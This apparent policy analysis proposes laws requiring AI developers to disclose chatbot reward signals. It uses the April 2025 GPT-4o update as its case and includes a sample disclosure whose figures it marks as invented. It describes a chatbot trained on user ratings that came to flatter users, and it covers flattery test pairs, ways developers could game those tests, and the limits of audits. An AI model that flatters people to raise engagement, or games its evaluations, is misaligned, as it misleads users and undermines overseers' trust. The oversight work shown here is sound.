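| AI Act, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | What the model is designed to optimise for | AI Office, on request | None in an answer like the official sample; signal and rough weight in a full one |
| AI Act, Article 91 | Yes | Anything needed to check compliance | AI Office, on request | All three, if an official asked |
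| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Summary of training content | Public | A hint of the signal |
| California AB 2013 | Yes | Twelve topics on training data | Public | A hint of the signal |
| Minnesota's ranking law | Not ChatGPT | Weighting of quality and preferences; experiment results | Public | None |
| Better Feeds bills | Links and products in an answer, but not its text | Grouped weights, team metrics, holdout results | Public | None |
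| California SB 243 | Yes | Crisis referrals and suicide protocols | State suicide prevention office | None |
| Washington HB 2225, Oregon SB 1546 | Yes, though Oregon's may exclude ChatGPT | Crisis referrals and suicide protocols | Public | None |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Probably | Child risk assessments, safety policies, audits | Auditors and the Attorney General, with summaries for the public | None that it requires |
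| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (US bill) | High-impact models | Data sources and how developers train | Depends on federal rules | Perhaps the signal |

Only two provisions could have led to the disclosure of all three facts, and both depend on an official knowing what to ask. The information companies must publish without a request concerns training data, feeds or child safety.

The laws have this gap because they were written to address other complaints. Copyright holders wanted to know whose work a model had learned from, parents wanted chatbots to stop giving children advice about suicide, and critics of social media wanted to know how feeds rank posts. None of these groups needed a list of reward signals. The AI Act does require providers to document what their models are optimized for, but it keeps that documentation confidential.

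A law that would have required disclosure of the April update in time could combine the content requirement in Annex XI of the AI Act, the deadline in AB 2013 (before a substantial modification) and the audience in the Better Feeds bills.

### China's register and the FTC's orders

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022 (Toner, Creemers and Webster's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022). Services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people must file details within ten working days of launch, including a self-assessment and a text for publication, according to the Guangzhou Municipal Government's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The register of these filings opened with 30 algorithms in August 2022 (Carnegie Endowment, 2022), and later rules extended it to generative systems (ChinaTalk,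 *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*). Baidu's chatbot ERNIE has two filings, one for consumers and one for business customers. By the end of March 2025, companies had filed 346 generative services under a related procedure (China Daily, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025).

The published notices include a field for the algorithm's purpose, but companies tend to use it to describe what the product does. Youku's *优酷算法推荐服务公示* gives the purpose of the video site's search algorithm as helping users quickly find what they want to watch. Wanxiang's *算法原理及信息处理情况说明* gives the purpose of an image generator as letting people try on clothes virtually and enjoy social platforms more. The notice for Alibaba's AI assistant Quark, *夸克智能服务算法及模型备案公示说明*, is more informative. In it, the company discloses that it trained the model with reinforcement learning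 and may use clicks, browsing and feedback for further training. It doesn't disclose whether it uses the feedback to calculate the reward, so a similar notice for GPT-4o could have stayed the same through the April update.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, sent orders to seven companies that offer chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) asks how they make money from engagement and what they have done to make chats longer or more frequent. It also asks how they trained and fine-tuned each product, and requests research on engagement or negative effects, including A/B tests. Companies must explain each material change since January 2022, including when and why it was made. A full answer from OpenAI should therefore have included the new signal and the test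 results. The order does not ask for reward signals by name or their weights.

A company official must swear to the answers, but the FTC will report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. Its report was still unpublished in June 2026, when Chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested that it could give lawmakers the evidence they need on companion chatbots (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). The FTC has since confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers, but declined to give details (Telecompaper, *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*).

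### Reward Reports, an earlier template

Researchers designed a document for this purpose, the reward report, before ChatGPT existed. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed it as a companion to datasheets, which describe datasets, and model cards, which describe trained models. Neither covers what the developer chose to optimize. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a template with six sections: system details, the intent of the optimization, the people and institutions affected, implementation, evaluation and maintenance.

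Three of its questions bear directly on GPT-4o. Developers list the metrics in the reward, list separately the metrics they use to tune the system but leave out of the reward, and explain how they scaled several terms into one total. They also keep a changelog of when and why they changed the system. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference from other documentation, because a system that learns from its users can change after its first report.

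They tried the template on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and meant to improve through users' feedback. They worked with its designers and raised questions such as whether Meta judged the chatbot by conversation length or by the ratio of negative to positive feedback, how often Meta would retrain the model, and which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline.

The template is better at prompting reflection than at getting specific answers from companies. For example, developers are asked how they decided the scaling, but not what the scaling is. A company could answer that it balanced several signals through careful testing and disclose no more than OpenAI did in May 2025. A legal version needs fewer questions, with answers that someone can check.

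### A fuller answer in the AI Act's form

The entry on the training process in the Code of Practice's form could include this instruction:

> For each version of the model, list the reward signals used in post-training. For each signal, state:
>
> (a) what it rewards or penalizes, and whose judgements or actions it comes from, including any used to train a reward model;
>
> (b) when you added, removed or substantially changed it;
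>
> (c) its influence on the total reward, to the nearest 10%, and how you estimated this.
>
> List any other measure you used to select training examples or to choose between versions. Give the size, length and results of each user experiment you relied on in deciding whether to release a version.

If a company adds thumbs-up ratings to the data behind its main reward model, the end of item (a) in the draft would require it to trace the reward model back to those ratings. Otherwise, the company could truthfully report a single signal called "the reward model" without disclosing the ratings.

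Item (c) uses influence because a signal's weight can mislead when signals vary by different amounts. One way to estimate influence is to take 1,000 prompts with two answers each, score every pair with and without the signal, and count how often the higher-scoring answer changes. In the business plan example, user ratings would change which answer scores higher if they made up half of the reward, but not if they made up a fifth. A signal that changed the result in 180 of the 1,000 pairs would have an influence of 18%, which the company would report as 20%.

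These figures need not add up to 100%, since two signals often favor the same answer. They also depend on the prompts. Automatic checks might decide which answer is preferred for every programming question but for none about divorce, so a company should report its figures for general conversation separately from those for coding and mathematics.

The recommended length for the form's entry is 400 words, which is enough for most of this if the experiments go in an attachment. The AI Office and the Code's signatories could revise the form without new legislation. Under Article 53(6), the Commission can amend Annex XI by delegated act to keep up with technological developments, so it could add the wording there to bind companies outside the Code, such as Meta. The European Parliament or the Council could object. In the meantime, the AI Office can send a provider the same questions under Article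 91 if it links them to a duty in the Act.

### A public version

The public does not need everything the AI Office needs. A shorter duty could read:

> By the day a new version reaches users, publish the kinds of reward signal used to train it, the influence of each to the nearest 10%, and what has changed since the previous version. Summarize the results of any user experiment relied on in deciding to release it.

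The draft would keep exact weights, the reward model and individual users' ratings private. It also doesn't require disclosure of the instructions to raters. Such a requirement would be useful, but it is harder to defend in a US court when the instructions concern political subjects.

Any company could voluntarily disclose its chatbot's reward signals. A binding EU duty to do so would probably require amending the AI Act, because Article 53(1)(d) covers only the content used for training. The AI Office could use its existing template to ask for less, such as whether users' ratings were among the data used to reward answers.

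California could add the draft to AB 2013 as a thirteenth topic, and the law's existing deadline would suit it. This would require an amendment, which would be at risk if xAI won its First Amendment case.

### Better Feeds definitions for generated answers

The simplest way to bring chatbots into the Better Feeds bill would be to add generated answers to the definition of an item. But the bill's holdout rule would then make a chatbot company keep some users on an old model for a year whenever it retrained the new one, unless officials granted an exemption. Separate definitions would avoid this:

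> "Generated response" means text, images, audio or video that an online platform's software composes for a user. "Training weights" means the relative influence of each reward signal used to train that software, whether or not the signal is used when a user receives a response. "Engagement" includes a rating that a user gives to a generated response during or immediately after a conversation, however the platform words the question.

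The bill's disclosure section would then require companies to disclose training weights as well as ranking weights. Its rule on team metrics would cover "teams responsible for training software that composes generated responses, including research teams", which addresses the argument that post-training staff do research and are not a product team. The definition of engagement would stop a company from classifying a thumbs-up as survey data by placing a question above the button.

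The bill's scope would also have to change, because it covers only platforms that use personal data to select or order items. An earlier text, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds*, had no such condition. The amended bill could cover any service that offers generated responses to more than, say, 10,000 people in the state, whether or not the chatbot keeps information about them. Each state would need to pass a new law, but sponsors who reintroduce the bill could add these definitions.

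### A training-objective item in chatbot reports

State laws on companion chatbots need less detail. A report or risk assessment could include one item:

> State whether you trained the chatbot to increase any of the following, or used any of them to choose between versions: users' ratings, the number or length of conversations, return visits, or purchases. For each, state whether you used data from children.

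A company can answer this in a few lines, and a false answer is easier to prove than a false claim that it values users' well-being. The item would also help enforce Washington's ban on excessive praise "designed to" prolong use, because a "yes" about longer conversations would be evidence of that purpose. Companies will probably resist it for that reason.

To require companies to disclose chatbot reward signals, California's legislature would have to amend SB 243, which limits the yearly report to the information it lists, or add the disclosure to the contents of a risk assessment under Adam's Law. The FTC could ask companies for the same information in a new order without waiting for Congress or the states.

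| Draft | Who could adopt it | New legislation? |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller answer in the form | AI Office and signatories, or the Commission by delegated act | No |
| Public version in the EU | European Parliament and Council | Yes, unless companies volunteer |
| Public version in California | State legislature | Yes, an amendment to AB 2013 |
| Better Feeds definitions | State legislatures | Yes |
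| Training-objective item | State legislatures, or the FTC in a new order | Yes for the states, no for the FTC |

The EU's Digital Fairness Act might be another route, especially for companion chatbots outside the Digital Services Act's strictest rules. In its 2025 consultation, the Commission asked about addictive design and unfair personalization in consumer products, which can occur in services with fewer than 45 million users. But a ban on addictive design alone would not disclose a reward signal. Like a prosecutor in Washington, consumer authorities could show that a chatbot flatters children but not know why. The Act would cover the reward signal if it also required companies to record what they trained a product to increase and give that record to the authorities. The training-objective item could serve as that record with little change.

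### A sample disclosure for GPT-4o

The sample below applies the drafts to the April 2025 update and adds a test for flattery. OpenAI published some of the information, and the rest is invented to show what a complete answer would look like.

| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Version | GPT-4o update, released 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI |
| Reward signals | A primary signal, and a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | OpenAI |
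| Source of the primary signal | Paid raters' choices between answers, with instructions to prefer accurate ones | Invented |
| Influence of user ratings | 20% in general conversation, 0% in coding | Invented |
| Other changes | Better use of memory and fresher data | OpenAI |
| Measures used to choose the version | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | OpenAI |
| User experiment | 50,000 users for 7 days. Thumbs-up ratings rose from 70% to 74% of all ratings, and conversations per user rose by 3% | Direction of the overall result from OpenAI; details and figures invented |
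| Test for flattery | The total reward favored the flattering answer in 320 of 500 pairs, against 240 for the previous version | Invented |
| Testers' doubts | Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off | OpenAI |

A reader could have noticed that user ratings were both part of the reward and one of the measures used to choose the version. The row on flattery would have been the clearest warning. A duty to report reward signals would not by itself make a company test for flattery, so the law has to require that test separately.

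The row on testers' doubts belongs in the confidential version, since a state would have trouble compelling a company to publish staff opinions.

### Many signals that change often

Developers may object that they use too many signals to list. The Knight-Georgetown Institute accepts that, for feeds, disclosing hundreds or thousands of metrics would produce "a sea of information with no guide" to which ones matter.

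For chatbots, a threshold would help by letting a company list only signals with an influence of at least 5% and describe the rest in a sentence. The company should first combine signals from the same source. Otherwise it could split user ratings into separate signals for cooking, travel, health and so on, each with an influence of 4%, and list none of them.

The drafts would not require frequent reports, because they require one for each released version and not for each adjustment. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its engineers test many small adjustments separately before combining them, and that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It would therefore have written about five reports. After the April failure, OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, and those announcements could include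 a short list of reward changes.

### Learned rewards that resist description

A harder objection is that even the developer may not know what its reward model scores highly. The developer might sincerely describe the signal as "helpfulness" when the model has learned to give higher scores to long and confident answers.

This is a reason to require companies to test the reward as well as describe it. In the sample, the company scores 500 pairs of answers that have the same content but differ in how much they flatter the user, and the more flattering answer scores higher in 320 pairs. If flattery had no effect, that number would be about 250, so the result suggests that flattery raises the score. Similar sets of pairs could test whether answers score higher when they are confident but wrong, or when they end by inviting the user to keep talking.

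Such tests find only the problems that somebody thought to look for. They also use ordinary answers, while a model in training may produce unusual ones that score higher. A company that passed all the tests could still produce a chatbot that behaves unpleasantly in some new way, and would learn of it only by observing the chatbot.

### Engagement without an engagement reward

A company can also optimize for engagement without rewarding it in training. Suppose it trains five versions of a chatbot with the same reward, and 40%, 41%, 42%, 43% and 44% of test users return the next day. If the company releases the fifth version because its return rate is highest, and chooses the same way after every round of training, the chatbot will probably become better at bringing people back, even though a list of its reward signals would not include return visits.

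The drafts therefore cover measures used to choose between versions, much as the Reward Reports template covers metrics outside the reward. They also cover measures used to select training examples, because a company could train the model to imitate the conversations that users enjoyed most.

The training-objective item would still miss some product decisions, since a company can make a chatbot more engaging after training by changing its system prompt, giving it a memory or sending notifications. Team metrics are the best source for these decisions, because a team that has to raise weekly use may do so in any of these ways. The training-objective item could also cover "instructions given to the chatbot", though this would make the answer longer.

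### Gaming

People who know that thumbs-up ratings influence a chatbot could organize campaigns to praise answers that favor a brand or a political party. OpenAI has already disclosed that it uses the ratings, so publishing a figure of 20% would only give them an idea of how much a campaign might achieve. A spammer would learn more from the disclosure of a signal that rewarded links to particular news sites. The public version names kinds of signal, so it could describe this one as "quality of sources" without listing the sites.

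Companies are more likely to game the tests. If the 500 flattery pairs were public, a developer could train its reward model on them and get a perfect score while the chatbot kept flattering users with different wording. An assessor should therefore keep some pairs secret and replace them regularly.

### What auditors and embedded assessors could verify

A company might also report an influence of 10% when the true figure was 40%. Knowingly giving a false answer is risky when the company faces fines under the AI Act or is answering the FTC under oath, but only if someone can discover that the answer is false.

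Testing a chatbot from outside cannot show whether its answers result from its training or from software that adjusts its output. Camargo (2026) proves a simple version of this in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*. Suppose a model would call a business plan "brilliant" 10% of the time and "risky" 90% of the time. Software that adjusts the probabilities before each answer could multiply the first by 5 and the second by 0.556, making both about 50%. Another model might give the same answers at the same rates because its training rewarded praise. An outsider who saw only the answers could not tell the two systems apart, however many questions they asked. Camargo concludes that an auditor needs privileged access or technical proof of what software is running.

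An ordinary auditor who visits once a year could compare the disclosure with the training settings for each version. This would catch a signal the company had left out by mistake, but not one it had also removed from the files it showed the auditor.

An embedded assessor, meaning an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access like an employee's, could check whether the disclosed signals and weights add up to the rewards in the training log. Suppose the records list three signals with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and one answer scored 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 on them. Its total reward should be 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.72. If the log shows 0.81, either the weights are wrong or something is missing from the list. The reason may be innocent, such as a bonus for short answers that nobody thought to mention, but the company would have to explain it. The assessor could repeat this check for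 thousands of answers and also run the flattery pairs through the reward model.

When user ratings are mixed into a reward model's training data, their influence costs more to verify. The assessor cannot switch the ratings off, so the company would have to train a second reward model without them and compare the two. A large developer could probably afford this once or twice a year, but not for every update.

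Assessors do not need to check every report. If an assessor checks the reports on two of five updates, chosen at random, and would detect any false report it checked, a company that lied about one update has a 40% chance of being caught. Engineers can also report a false disclosure to the AI Office in confidence, and the two measures together might be a reasonable deterrent.

It is much harder to confirm that a company did not use a particular signal. An assessor can find no trace of conversation length in the reward code even though another team used it to choose example answers for an earlier stage of training. Besides checking one team's files, the assessor would need to interview staff, read launch decisions and trace the training data back to its source.

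All these checks depend on records that a company might otherwise delete. The Code's ten-year retention rule covers only the documentation, not the reward model, logged scores or experiment data. A short retention duty should accompany the drafts. It could require companies to keep these materials, with users' identities removed, for two years after they withdraw a version, so that an assessor could still examine an update that lasted less than a week.
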